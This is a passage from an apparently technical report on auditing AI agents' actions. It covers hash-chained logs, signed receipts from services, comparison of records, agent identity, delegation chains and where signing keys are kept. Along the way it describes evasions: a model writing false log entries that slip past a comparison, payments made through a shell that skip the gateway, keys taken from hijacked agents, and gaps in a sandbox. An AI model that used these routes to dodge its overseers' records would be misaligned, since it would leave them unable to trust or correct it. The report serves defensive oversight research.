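These records can be wrong even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, and each record looked complete.

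Dai and colleagues also added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false records. It omitted a reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This follows from the definition of tamper-evidence, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had changed them.

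| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Newer models might do better, but a reader with only one account of events has nothing to compare it with.

### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

Kuehlewind and Birkholz proposed an architecture in May 2026 and revised it in September as *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026). In their design, the user's software, the agent and the external service each record their own behaviour. All three send their records to an auditing service, which stores them and can register them in a transparency log. Auditors then read the records and check them against each other.

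The architecture has four record types:

| Type | What it captures | Example from the payment dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | R1 and R5 |
| Action | A call, at the point where it takes effect | R4 |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | The agent lets a second agent pay one invoice |
| Authorization transition | A permission granted, narrowed, revoked or expired | The user lowers the limit to 500 |

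The gateway's decision, R3, doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

Records of authorization transitions are particularly useful when a limit changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical buyer who authorizes an agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake during a negotiation lasting several days, and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. A record of the original grant alone would make the purchase look authorized, but the ordered series of transitions shows which limit was in force when the agent closed the deal.

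All records of one task carry the same trace identifier. Each record also identifies the event that led to it, the party that acted and the party it acted for, so an auditor can collect records from several organisations and trace a payment back to the instruction that led to it.

The agent passes these identifiers on to the service, so a dishonest agent could attach a payment to the wrong instruction. The service would record the misleading reference as received. The draft allows an access token to carry the identifiers, and if the authorization server signs that token, the agent cannot change the identifiers unnoticed. A shared identifier also lets outside services link a user's activities, so the draft suggests using a different identifier for each service where they don't need to match.

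The architecture's sample action record omits a call's arguments, such as the amount and the payee, as does the draft that Zhao criticises for this omission. However, the sample's fields are only placeholders.

### Why an agent's own record is not enough

Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records its own actions "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party." The agent's signature comes from the operator's side, so it cannot prove that a user set a limit of 5,000 if the user denies it.

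The claim does not hold for records that go against the operator's interest. If the agent signs a record that gives the limit as 500, the user can present it as evidence that the operator's system had that limit, and the operator would find the record hard to disown. An agent's record can therefore bind its operator, but it cannot bind the user or prove that the agent left nothing out.

The draft's remedy is an auditing service separate from the user, the agent and the tools. This service converts the signals it observes into a standard format and signs the result, so it partly produces the records that it keeps. A conversion error could change 500 to 5,000, and the service would sign the wrong figure. The service should also keep the producers' original signed messages.

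The September revision also lets each agent run its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This avoids a separate connection but, according to the draft, requires more trust in the party running the agent. It would suit two companies that each keep a copy of the other's records better than a user who has no store.

The architecture has little formal standing so far. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kuehlewind, 2026), a request for an IETF meeting on the subject, was marked as declined on 6 July 2026. According to the draft itself, the architecture cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

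### Who signs, and what they can still lie about

Several systems issue signed receipts for agents' actions. They differ mainly in who holds the signing key, and each choice rules out some false claims but not others.

| Signer | What the receipt helps to show | A lie that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The operator's side made this statement | The agent reports a payment it never made |
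| The agent's runtime | The model did not invent the tool call | The operator uses the runtime's key to invent one |
| The operator's gateway | The gateway allowed or blocked the call | The gateway reports a limit the user never set |
| The service called | The service acknowledges the request and its result | The service misstates the amount or denies the request |
| An independent party | Somebody outside the transaction vouches for it | The independent party colludes, or signs a false report it received |

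*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime, the software that executes the model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model cannot reach. If the model's reply to the user lists an invoice as paid but no receipt exists, the software can flag the statement as invented. The receipt protects the operator from the model's mistakes, but because it uses a shared-key tag, it doesn't protect the user from the operator.

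*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a gateway receipt that identifies the decision maker, the tool, the policy result and the time. Anyone with the public key can verify it offline. In the payment dispute, the receipt would show that the gateway approved 4,800, which the operator already says.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses two signatures. The agent signs first, and then an enforcement service signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision together. Neither can change the receipt afterwards without the other's key. However, an operator that holds both keys can write a new receipt and sign it twice, so a checker should establish how many organisations control the keys.

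An independent signer has to observe the action directly. If it only signs what the operator forwards, it adds little more than a timestamp. Figuera reports that Pipelock, a security gateway for agents, plans to offer independent third-party signing but has not released it.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. They note that signing commits the organisation to the records' accuracy but does not prove that the actions happened.

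### Sello: receipts from the service that was called

Figuera puts the signature in the hands of the service that receives the agent's call, since it sees the request directly and is usually independent of the operator. The protocol, named Sello, assumes that an attacker may control both the agent and the operator's systems. In the payment example, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the payment service a request and an authorization token. The token contains the user's public encryption key and a list of acceptable logs, and its issuer has signed it.
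2. The service verifies the token, then makes or refuses the payment.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, an identifier for the agent, and hashes of the request and response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the user's public key, so that only the user can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It submits the receipt to a public log with witnesses, which returns a proof of inclusion.

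To find the receipt, the user hashes the token and searches the logs for entries marked with that hash. The user's software checks that each entry identifies the log it came from and that the proof matches a root the witnesses countersigned. It then looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The token's signature stops the agent from replacing the user's encryption key. It gives no protection if the operator issues the tokens, because the operator could create a second token with its own encryption key and give that to the agent. The user would then search the log for the wrong hash. The user or an independent identity provider should issue the token.

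The standard receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the user cannot read the amount from it. A user who has the exact request can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. Sello also lets services add their own fields, and a payment service should use one for the amount.

Proving to a court what a receipt says is also awkward, because the service signed the encrypted version. If the user hands over the private key, the court can read every other receipt encrypted to that key. A separate key pair for each agent would limit the exposure.

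Sello compares when a service's key was revoked with when the log added a receipt, to catch receipts that a thief backdates using the stolen key. Forgeries logged before the revocation still pass.

#### What a receipt costs

Figuera measured the protocol on an Apple M2 laptop. Each figure is a median from ten runs of 1,000 receipts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for the service to create a receipt | 0.45 milliseconds |
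| Time for the user to verify one | 0.28 milliseconds |
| Size of a signed, encrypted receipt | 467 bytes |

At this size, 100,000 receipts would take up about 47 MB, and a user could verify them as a batch in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the time needed to reach a real one. A service can avoid that delay by answering the agent first and logging the receipt afterwards, but a crash in between could lose the receipt.

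#### What receipts from services miss

An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the user cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted somewhere else. Figuera suggests that certain services could publish regular signals during a session, so that a missing signal would raise suspicion. The protocol does not yet include this idea, and an operator could block that traffic.

A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. A false receipt is harder to hide if a real transaction would involve several services, since the others would have no matching receipts. For an invoice, the user could check with the supplier or look at a bank statement.

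A dishonest service might re-issue an old event as a new one by encrypting and signing it again. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and have the same token, action, hashes and time to the nearest second. A service that changed the time on the copy would get past this rule, and the user would again need a bank statement to see that only one payment took place.

The log's keeper can also cause gaps. It might return only 10 valid receipts when the log holds 20, and those 10 would pass every check. The user could check for missing receipts by downloading the whole log or querying several logs that hold the same receipts. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello does not yet support this.

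The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services would bear the cost, while users would get most of the benefit. Regulators could require services to issue receipts, customers might pay more for services that do, or payment networks could refuse to settle transactions without receipts. The last option seems the most promising for a purchasing agent, because a payment network can set conditions for all the services that use it.

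### Comparing the agent's account with the service's

When the agent and the payment service keep separate records, an auditor can compare them. R2 is the agent's proposal to pay 4,800, R5 is its report that it has paid, and R4 is the payment service's own record.

| What the auditor finds | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| R2, R4 and R5 agree on 4,800 and the payee | Both sides give the same account of the payment | Whether the user authorised it |
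| R2 gives 4,800 and R4 gives 8,400 | The amount changed on the way, or one record is false | Who is responsible |
| R5 reports failure and R4 shows a payment | The agent's report conflicts with the service's record | Whether the agent lied or never got the response |
| R2 and R5 exist but R4 is missing | Nothing from the service supports the agent's report | Whether the service failed to pay, lost the record or withheld it |
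| R4 exists but R2 and R5 are missing | The service recorded a payment that the agent's log lacks | Whether the agent sent the request |

Agreement between R4 and R5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent usually learns the result from the service. If the service falsely replies "paid", both records will still match even though no money moved. A bank statement is better confirmation, since it comes from neither the agent nor the service. None of these records helps with R1.

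A disagreement shows that something went wrong but not who caused it. The auditor can narrow this down by asking the service for the request it received. If that request has the operator's signature and is for 8,400, the error happened on the operator's side. If the signed request is for 4,800, the service charged or recorded the wrong amount.

A missing record proves little unless the auditor knows that the record belongs in the log and that the log is otherwise complete. In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict for that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The gateway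 could prevent this uncertainty by recording which program sent each message.

The auditor should therefore compare the records in both directions. Checking each payment in the agent's log against the service's log reveals payments the agent invented, while checking the service's log against the agent's reveals payments the agent omitted.

### Keeping a missing record separate from a failure

An auditor who has to give a simple yes or no may treat a missing record as a pass, or as proof of wrongdoing. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a protocol that avoids both errors. It divides the evidence about an action into four kinds of record:

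- A **decision** record states what the policy check decided, as R3 does.
- A **control** record states that one side sent an instruction, that the other side received it, or that delivery failed.
- An **execution** record states whether the action ran, failed or was suppressed, as R4 does.
- An **effect** record states what somebody observed afterwards, such as money leaving the account.

An earlier record cannot replace a later one, because an approved payment may never have reached the service, and an executed payment may have gone to the wrong account. An effect record also includes whether the observer was independent of the party that acted. The checker accepts a claim of independence only if it can verify the claim.

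For the payment, the control record contains a hash of the action the gateway authorised, and the execution record contains a hash of the action the service carried out. If both sides describe the payment in exactly the same bytes, differing hashes mean that somebody changed the action in between. Otherwise, the hashes can differ even when the amounts agree, for example if one side writes "4800" and the other "4,800.00".

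Each check has one of five results:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | The authorised and executed hashes match |
| Failure | The hashes differ |
| Missing | The auditor has no execution record |
| Not evaluated | The execution record refers to an invalid decision record |
| Indeterminate | One record says the payment ran and another says it failed, with no way to order them |

The overall result is a failure if any check fails, and incomplete if any check is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. So an operator cannot pass by withholding R4.

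Abak notes that "satisfied" applies only to the records the auditor received. The protocol is still experimental. An outside developer has built a verifier for the current version, but nobody has yet tested it with an independently built producer for that version.

### How many false records a comparison catches

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on coding agents. They kept a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness. It logged all messages between the harness and the model, the processes the agent started, and the files it changed. A program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records.

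The fairest test used 84 runs with a model from a vendor whose runs the researchers had not used to write the rules, and they fixed the rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 19 of 19 fabrications and 16 of 17 rewrites. In the 84 unaltered records, it raised no false alarms about fabrications or rewrites. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and these were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

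The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false statements that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A revised rule that lets each sentence in the ledger match only once caught all 50 attempts in the next round. Payment records would have the same weakness unless each payment had its own identifier.

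Message logs also fail if the harness gives the model the same false result that it puts in the record. In 14 runs, the researchers' software was set to change any failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. A test failed in 11 of these runs. The message log contained the false pass each time, but the process log revealed the failure because it had separately recorded how the test program ended.

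These results assume that the operator is honest and only the harness is at fault. The user in the payment dispute cannot assume the operator is honest, because an operator that controls both records can change them to match. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

A provider's copy could help with R1 if the operator's software included the spending limit in its messages to the model. If the provider's copy shows 500 and the operator's R1 now shows 5,000, the operator needs to explain the difference. If both show 5,000, the user may still have typed 500, because the provider received only what the operator's software sent.

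## Identities that stay attached to the same agent

An auditor who compares the operator's records with a payment service's relies on the agent names in them. If "agent-42" appears in both logs, the auditor assumes that the name refers to the same agent in both, and that this is the agent the operator lists under that name today. Hashes and signatures don't guarantee either assumption.

### When an operator reissues a name

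Suppose the operator runs its purchasing agent as agent-42 from January and retires it in June. In July another team starts a travel-booking agent with a limit of 300 euros and names it agent-42 too. In September the user disputes a payment of 4,800 euros made in May.

The auditor looks up agent-42 and finds the travel agent. The payment now appears to be 16 times over the limit, and the wrong team has to explain it. Nobody has changed a record, and the hash chain still matches the value the witness stored, but the old agent's signature on R2 fails under the key now listed for agent-42, which looks like tampering. If the operator forgot to cancel the old agent's permissions, the travel agent may also be able to pay invoices.

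Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoulAuth*, treat crediting a successful login to the wrong lasting identity as a core security failure. They require that an agent keep its identity when its key or machine changes, and that later changes not alter which agent past events belong to. Their software only partly meets the second requirement.

Current drafts still allow the agent-42 problem. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), an IETF draft on naming software, advises against reassigning identifiers because this can confuse audit trails, but allows it where an organisation's policy intends it. *AI-Auth* (2026), an IETF draft on authenticating agents, requires an identifier to stay stable for the lifetime of the identity. Agent-42 arguably meets that requirement, since the first identity had ended before the second began. An audit trail needs a stricter rule under which operators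 never reissue an identifier, even after the agent is gone.

The easiest way to follow this rule is to give each agent a long random identifier and treat a name like "agent-42" only as a label. In Rosomakho and Salowey's format, the identifier is a web-style address that starts with the organisation's domain, such as wimse://operator.example/workload/ followed by the random part. Checkers must compare the whole address, because two companies can each have an agent-42.

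### Permanent identifiers and replaceable keys

An agent's keys can't be permanent. Thieves steal them, machines fail, and signature schemes become weak. The identifier therefore has to be separate from the key, with a dated history connecting the two:

| Identifier | Public key | Valid from | Valid until | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| af3e… | Key 1 | 10 January | 1 April | Routine replacement |
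| af3e… | Key 2 | 1 April | 20 May, 14:00 | Suspected theft |
| af3e… | Key 3 | 20 May, 14:00 | 30 June | Agent retired |

To check a signature from 12 May, the auditor finds the key that was valid on that date, Key 2, and verifies the signature with it. The date must come from an outside timestamp. The operator can destroy each private key once it is retired, but somebody has to keep the public keys as long as anyone may need to check the records.

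A checker must also establish when a key was revoked, not only whether it was. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed identity card for each agent. When the agent gets a new key, a registry revokes the old card and issues another with the same identity details. An auditor who looked only at the old card's current status would reject every signature made under it. Fernandez's verifier for human approvals avoids this by accepting a signature made before the revocation and flagging that the key was revoked later.

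An operator that can edit the key history can attribute records to any agent, for example by adding a backdated key. The key history therefore needs the same protection as the log, including outside witnesses.

Retired agents also need to stay on the list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Retirement ends the agent's authority without deleting its entry.

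### How a running agent proves its identity

The text "agent-42" in a record proves nothing, because any program can write it. Workload identity is the usual way for software to prove which program it is. A workload is a running piece of software, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat an agent as one kind of workload. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The agent's software starts and generates its own key pair.
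2. The platform that started it tells an issuer which workload it is.
3. The issuer signs a credential containing the identifier, the public key and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
4. When the agent calls a service, it presents the credential and uses the private key to prove that the credential is its own.
5. Before the credential expires, the agent obtains another.

Many agents instead use an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. Surapani and colleagues note that a service receiving an API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. Someone who copies a workload credential cannot use it without the private key.

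Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft, but they leave more credentials to archive. An agent that changes its key every hour uses 8,760 keys a year, and a dispute may arise long after all of them have expired. The operator should store each credential with the records it supports, which takes about 9 MB a year at 1 KB per credential.

Workload identity shows which software made the call, but not on whose behalf. A payment service may identify the purchasing agent but not the user whose money the agent is allowed to spend.

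### What the identity has to fix

An auditor who asks which agent made a payment may have several questions in mind:

| Detail | Question it answers | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Which copy sent the request? | An identifier for each copy |
| Model version | Did a faulty release misread the invoice? | The version name, or a hash of the model |
| Instructions | Did the operator tell the agent to pay quickly? | A hash of the standing instructions |
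| Tools | Could the agent make payments at all? | The list of tools and their descriptions |
| Owner | Who has to explain the payment? | The organisation and a responsible person |

No single detail is enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a model's hash a partial identifier, because all agents that use the same release share it. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the operator usually can't compute the hash and has to trust the version name the provider reports.

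InterSAGE's identity card covers the developer, a hash of the code, the operator and the setting where the agent runs. A different party controls each of these, so an attacker who takes over the operator's account still can't claim that another developer wrote the agent. But the code hash may miss much of what determines an agent's behaviour. If the agent calls a hosted model and loads its instructions at start-up, both can change while the hash stays the same.

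If the identifier included every detail of the agent, each edit to the instructions would create a new agent and split its history. If it includes no details, it may come to stand for something quite different. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns robots and other agents that keep learning, says that in this case "the name outlives the substrate it named".

A sensible compromise is to give each agent one permanent identifier with numbered versions. Each version specifies the agent's model, instructions, tools and owner from a given time, and every record identifies the version and instance that produced it. For an agent that learns continuously, the operator would have to save its state at intervals, and an auditor could know its state only approximately between saves.

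### Hard cases

#### Two copies running at once

Suppose the operator starts a second copy of the purchasing agent to handle a busy week, and the supplier receives 4,800 euros twice. If both copies use the same identifier, the log may not show whether one copy paid twice or each paid once, and these faults need different fixes.

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone can duplicate a container image, a saved model or an API key, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether two processes with the same copied memory are both the original. An auditor doesn't have to answer that question if each copy has its own instance identifier and generates its own key after it starts, so that copying the stored software doesn't copy the key.

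Rosomakho and Salowey let several instances share an identifier if the organisation wants to treat them as one workload. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish individual instances, which is the better rule for payments.

A snapshot of a running machine copies its signing key. The log can still reveal the copy if each instance numbers its records. Two different records signed with the same key and numbered 57 show that either two copies were running or one copy used the number twice.

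#### A model that changes during a task

An agent may receive an instruction on Monday and make the payment on Thursday, after the provider has replaced its model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* bases an agent's continuity on its identity, memory and code, so it would still count as the same agent with a new model. That definition helps establish who owns the agent, but not why it misread an invoice. The operator should therefore keep the agent's identifier, assign a new version and log when the model changed.

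The change may also affect the agent's authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of traceable identity, under which organisations should have an agent attested again when it or its model changes. Surapani and colleagues would also require new approval, or narrower permissions, when an agent gains a tool. Otherwise, an agent approved to read a calendar can gain the ability to make payments without anyone agreeing to it.

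#### Many agents behind one account

A service account is a login for software. If ten agents share one, the payment service's record, R4, identifies only the account. The auditor then needs the operator's logs to find out which agent paid, but the operator may itself be under suspicion.

Each agent should have its own credential. If the service allows only one account per customer, the gateway could attach a signed agent identifier to each request, and the service could store it with R4. Neither remedy covers agents that employees set up with shared keys and never register. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and suggest making registration easy enough that employees have little reason to avoid it.

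#### A sub-agent that lives for seconds

An agent may start a sub-agent to read one invoice and shut it down a few seconds later. Wang and colleagues would not give every such process a lasting identity, since responsibility can be assigned to the application that started it. InterSAGE instead gives each sub-agent a new key pair and its own card, which expires no later than its parent's card. Creating a key takes far less than a millisecond, but a request to the registry could take longer than the sub-agent's task.

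Whether a sub-agent needs its own key or only a unique name could depend on what it does. If it only reads a file for its parent, a unique name in the parent's log is probably enough. If it calls a payment service itself, it needs its own key, or the service will record the parent as the caller.

### Delegation chains from the user to the sub-agent

When a user's agent has a sub-agent pay an invoice, most systems record only one of the three. According to Tallam, common login schemes for acting on another's behalf pass on the original user's identity, while many internal networks authenticate only the immediate caller.

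Tallam's composite principal records the whole chain, as an ordered sequence Π = ⟨π(0), π(1), …, π(n)⟩. Each step π(i) contains a party's identifier p(i), its set of permissions K(i), the time of the delegation t(i) and how long the delegation lasts τ(i). Two rules limit what the last party can do:

- Nobody can pass on more than they have: K(i+1) ⊆ K(i).
- The permissions in force are those that appear in every step and have not expired: K* = K(0) ∩ K(1) ∩ … ∩ K(n).

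For the purchasing agent, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Party | Permission | Who signs the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(0) | The user | Pay invoices of up to 20,000 euros | The authority that registered the user |
| π(1) | The agent | Pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros | The user |
| π(2) | The sub-agent | Pay one invoice of up to 4,800 euros | The agent |

The sub-agent can pay at most 4,800 euros, even if an attacker takes it over. If the user had signed a limit of 500 euros in π(1), then π(2) would break the first rule and the system would reject it as malformed. The payment record contains the entire chain, so an auditor can read the user's signed limit there.

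Every delegation must expire, so an agent that works for months needs repeated renewals, each of which appears in the log. Each delegation step also records the permissions the delegating party had at the time, so a later promotion or demotion doesn't change the meaning of an old record.

Tallam says each signature covers the identifier, permissions, time and duration. If it covered only these, a signed step could be moved from one user's chain to another's. Suppose an agent works for two users and signs a step that lets a sub-agent pay an invoice for the first. Somebody could move that step into the second user's chain, where it would still verify. The permissions would stay within the second user's limits, but the payment would be charged to the wrong person. An implementation should prevent this by also signing a hash of all the earlier steps.

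#### The tree of agents in K-Veritas

A chain describes one line of authority, but an agent often starts several sub-agents at once. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) describe K-Veritas, which they built to sign records of scientific experiments and extended to agents. Every K-Veritas entry identifies the agent that acted and the top-level agent it belongs to. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the entry also includes the sub-agent's identifier.

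| Entry | Top-level agent | Acting agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Starts sub-agent A1 |
| 2 | A | A | Starts sub-agent A2 |
| 3 | A | A1 | Reads the invoice |
| 4 | A | A2 | Starts sub-agent A3 |
| 5 | A | A3 | Pays 4,800 euros |

An auditor can tell from entries 2 and 4 that A started A2 and A2 started A3. The entries form a hash chain, and an outside service signs the opening record and the last hash. If somebody later edits the log to attribute the payment to A1 or move A3 under a different parent, the chain no longer leads to the signed hash.

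Keita and Homan call this property agent nonrepudiation, but in this report's terms it is closer to tamper-evidence for the agents' names, because the sub-agents sign nothing. The outside service receives only hashes, so it would sign a log that named the wrong sub-agent from the start. As they describe it, the service signs the last hash only when the session closes, so an operator that controls the machine could rewrite the entries before then.

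### Who answers for an agent's signature

An agent is not a legal person, so a signature made with its key is useful only if it can be traced to someone who can be held responsible.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes tracing responsibility through keys. Investigators would start with the key or token that authorised an action and follow the delegations back to a master key, which would identify a legal entity and the human behind it. They would not have to decide whether "the same" AI had persisted. This also settles liability in the case of the two copies, because both copies' keys lead to the same operator.

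This works less well when several organisations are involved. The operator may blame the developer's code or the provider's model, and knowing who held the key doesn't settle the dispute. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approver, so that nobody has to identify one decisive actor afterwards. For the purchasing agent, the contract could make the operator answerable to the user for every payment made under the agent's identifier, and leave the operator to recover its losses from its suppliers.

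#### Tying a decision to a named person

Some actions need a person's approval. Fernandez's Accountability Proof Block is a signed record of a human decision about a halted agent. The signature identifies a named individual, whose public key is on a registered list. Changing the list requires a signed decision by someone already on it.

Suppose the gateway stops the 4,800-euro payment and a finance manager signs a decision to resume. The block shows that the operator's own manager, or somebody with that manager's key, accepted the payment. This makes it harder for the operator to blame the agent, but it does not show that the user had allowed the payment.

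It also does not show that the manager was entitled to decide. Fernandez deliberately leaves this to a separate access-control system. The block would still verify even if the manager could approve no more than 3,000 euros. An auditor therefore also needs a dated record of who held which powers.

A named person's signature doesn't prove that a person considered the case. In Fernandez's experiment, the simulated system halted 3,812 times. It recovered by itself from 2,012 halts and produced 1,800 signed decisions in the name of one registered person, "Alice". A programmed rule made all of these decisions, and under the default settings it chose "resume" every time. That was reasonable for testing the software, but a manager who left a signing key on a server to approve payments automatically would produce records that look just like those of careful human decisions.

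### Keeping the key where the agent cannot read it

If the agent's process holds the private key, an attacker who hijacks the agent with hidden instructions may be able to make it read the key and send it out. The attacker can then sign records from anywhere until someone notices and revokes the key. A contributor to the IETF's WIMSE mailing list argues that the part of an agent that deals with the language model should therefore not hold or use credentials directly.

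InterSAGE puts the key in a separate component, which Zou and colleagues call the kernel. The agent receives only a handle, a reference it can use to request a signature without seeing the key.

| Attack | Key in the agent's process | Key in a separate kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent copies the key | Possible | Blocked while the isolation holds |
| The attacker keeps signing after losing access to the agent | Possible until revocation | Blocked |
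| A hijacked agent requests a signature on a false record | Possible | Possible if the kernel signs whatever it receives |
| The operator signs a false record | Possible | Possible if the operator controls the kernel |

Zou and colleagues conclude that if a record has a valid signature and the agent's card is valid, the named agent performed the action. This follows only if the kernel writes the record from what it observed itself. Otherwise, the signature shows only that the agent, or whoever controlled it, asked for the signature.

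The protection also depends on where the kernel stores the key. InterSAGE has three storage tiers: a file with restricted permissions, the operating system's keychain, and a hardware enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. The restricted file is meant for testing and gives little protection if the agent's tools run under the account that owns it. An operator using this tier could plausibly deny a signature by claiming that someone stole the key. The design relies on an intact kernel and an honest registry. Zou and colleagues have not yet published performance measurements.

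K-Veritas keeps its signing key with an outside service, so the operator cannot sign in the service's name. But a service that receives only hashes can't check what it signs. A kernel on the operator's machine can observe the agent's actions, but the operator can tamper with the kernel.

### Permanent identifiers make people traceable

An identifier that always refers to the same agent can also reveal a lot about the agent's user. If a personal agent orders from a pharmacy, books a hotel and pays a lawyer under a single identifier, the three businesses can combine their records. A delivery address in one record is then enough to identify the user in all three, even if none of them contains the user's name.

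Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a delegation chain passed to another organisation shows who took part earlier, roughly how large the task was and how it was organised. Even a public log entry that contains only a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when.

Their draft suggests a separate identifier for each service, so the pharmacy would know the agent by one random name and the hotel would know it by another. Because each name would stay the same over time, the pharmacy could still recognise a returning agent and keep records that an auditor could attribute to it, but it could not match its records to the hotel's by name. When a task crosses into another company, the sender can likewise replace the whole earlier chain with one opaque identifier and keep the key to it. If an auditor needs to follow a task across services, the agent can encrypt the shared identifier so that only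 the auditor can read it.

These measures conflict with accountability in one respect, because somebody has to keep the list that connects the separate names to the agent. If only the operator keeps it, the operator can lose it, or claim after a dispute that the name in R4 belonged to another customer's agent. The operator could prevent such a claim by hashing each pair of names together with a long random number, and logging the hash before the agent first uses the new name. In a dispute over the payment, the operator would disclose only that pair and its random number. The auditor could check them against the log without learning which names the agent used at the pharmacy or the hotel. The contract should also give the user a copy of the list.

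If an agent uses a different name with each service, two services can still link those names through its payment card, its delivery address or the timing of its requests. Using separate names also makes it harder for services to warn each other about an agent that misbehaves.

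## Trusted recorders and the problem of missing records

A permanent identifier lets an auditor attribute each record to the right agent, but an unrecorded action has no identifier to look up. Suppose the purchasing agent pays the 4,800-euro invoice through the gateway, which produces records R1 to R5. It then pays another 2,000 euros by running a command in a shell, a program that executes typed commands. The second payment bypasses the gateway, so it isn't recorded. The chain over R1 to R5 still verifies, and its head matches the one the witness stored.

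A log is complete, for a given period and kind of action, if it contains a record of every such action in that period. Nobody can establish this from the log alone, because an agent that made one payment and an agent that made two but recorded only one can leave identical logs, including the hashes. The evidence has to come from other parties' records or from a recorder built so that no action can take effect without leaving a record.

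### Whether omitting an entry breaks the chain

Asqav is an open-source library that signs an agent's actions and links the entries in a hash chain. Its author, João André Gomes Marques, says in Help Net Security's *Asqav* that if someone "tries to omit one, the chain breaks and verification fails." Whether that is true depends on when the omission happens:

| What happens to R4 | What the chain reveals |
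|---|---|
| Someone deletes R4 after the recorder has linked R5 to it | The break, because R5 contains the hash of a missing record |
| Someone deletes R4 and R5, the newest entries | Nothing, unless an outsider has the number of entries |
| The recorder never writes R4 | Nothing, because R5 links to R3 and every check passes |

In the last case, a record is missing without any attack. Developers choose which functions Asqav signs, either by marking them in the code or by using a connector for one of five agent frameworks. An unmarked payment function runs normally and leaves no entry. Asqav can also sign actions while its server is unreachable and keep them in a local queue. If someone deletes the newest actions from that queue before it reaches the server, no outsider could have counted them.

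In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare is more careful about his own tool, AgentTrace, which records coding agents and can add a hash chain. He points out that a recorder attached to the agent's software may start after the session has begun, and that a process the agent launches may run outside it. He wants each report to show the result of the integrity check alongside a list of what the tool could not observe. He would also label each fact by its origin, so that a reader can tell whether "paid" came from the payment service's response or from the agent's summary. AgentTrace doesn't do this yet. Such labels would help, but a report can list only known gaps, and a payment made from a shell the tool never observed would not be among them.

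### Three requirements from the 1970s

In the early 1970s, a study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. The same requirements apply to a recorder: every action must pass through it, the agent must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tests a system designed to address all three. The system keeps its policy gate, rules and log outside the area where the agent can write, and enforces that boundary with a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on the agent. In tests with real attack commands, the sandbox blocked writes outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. One command deleted a decoy file on another drive without an error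 or warning. Moving the log to a second drive as a precaution might therefore have made it easier for the agent to delete.

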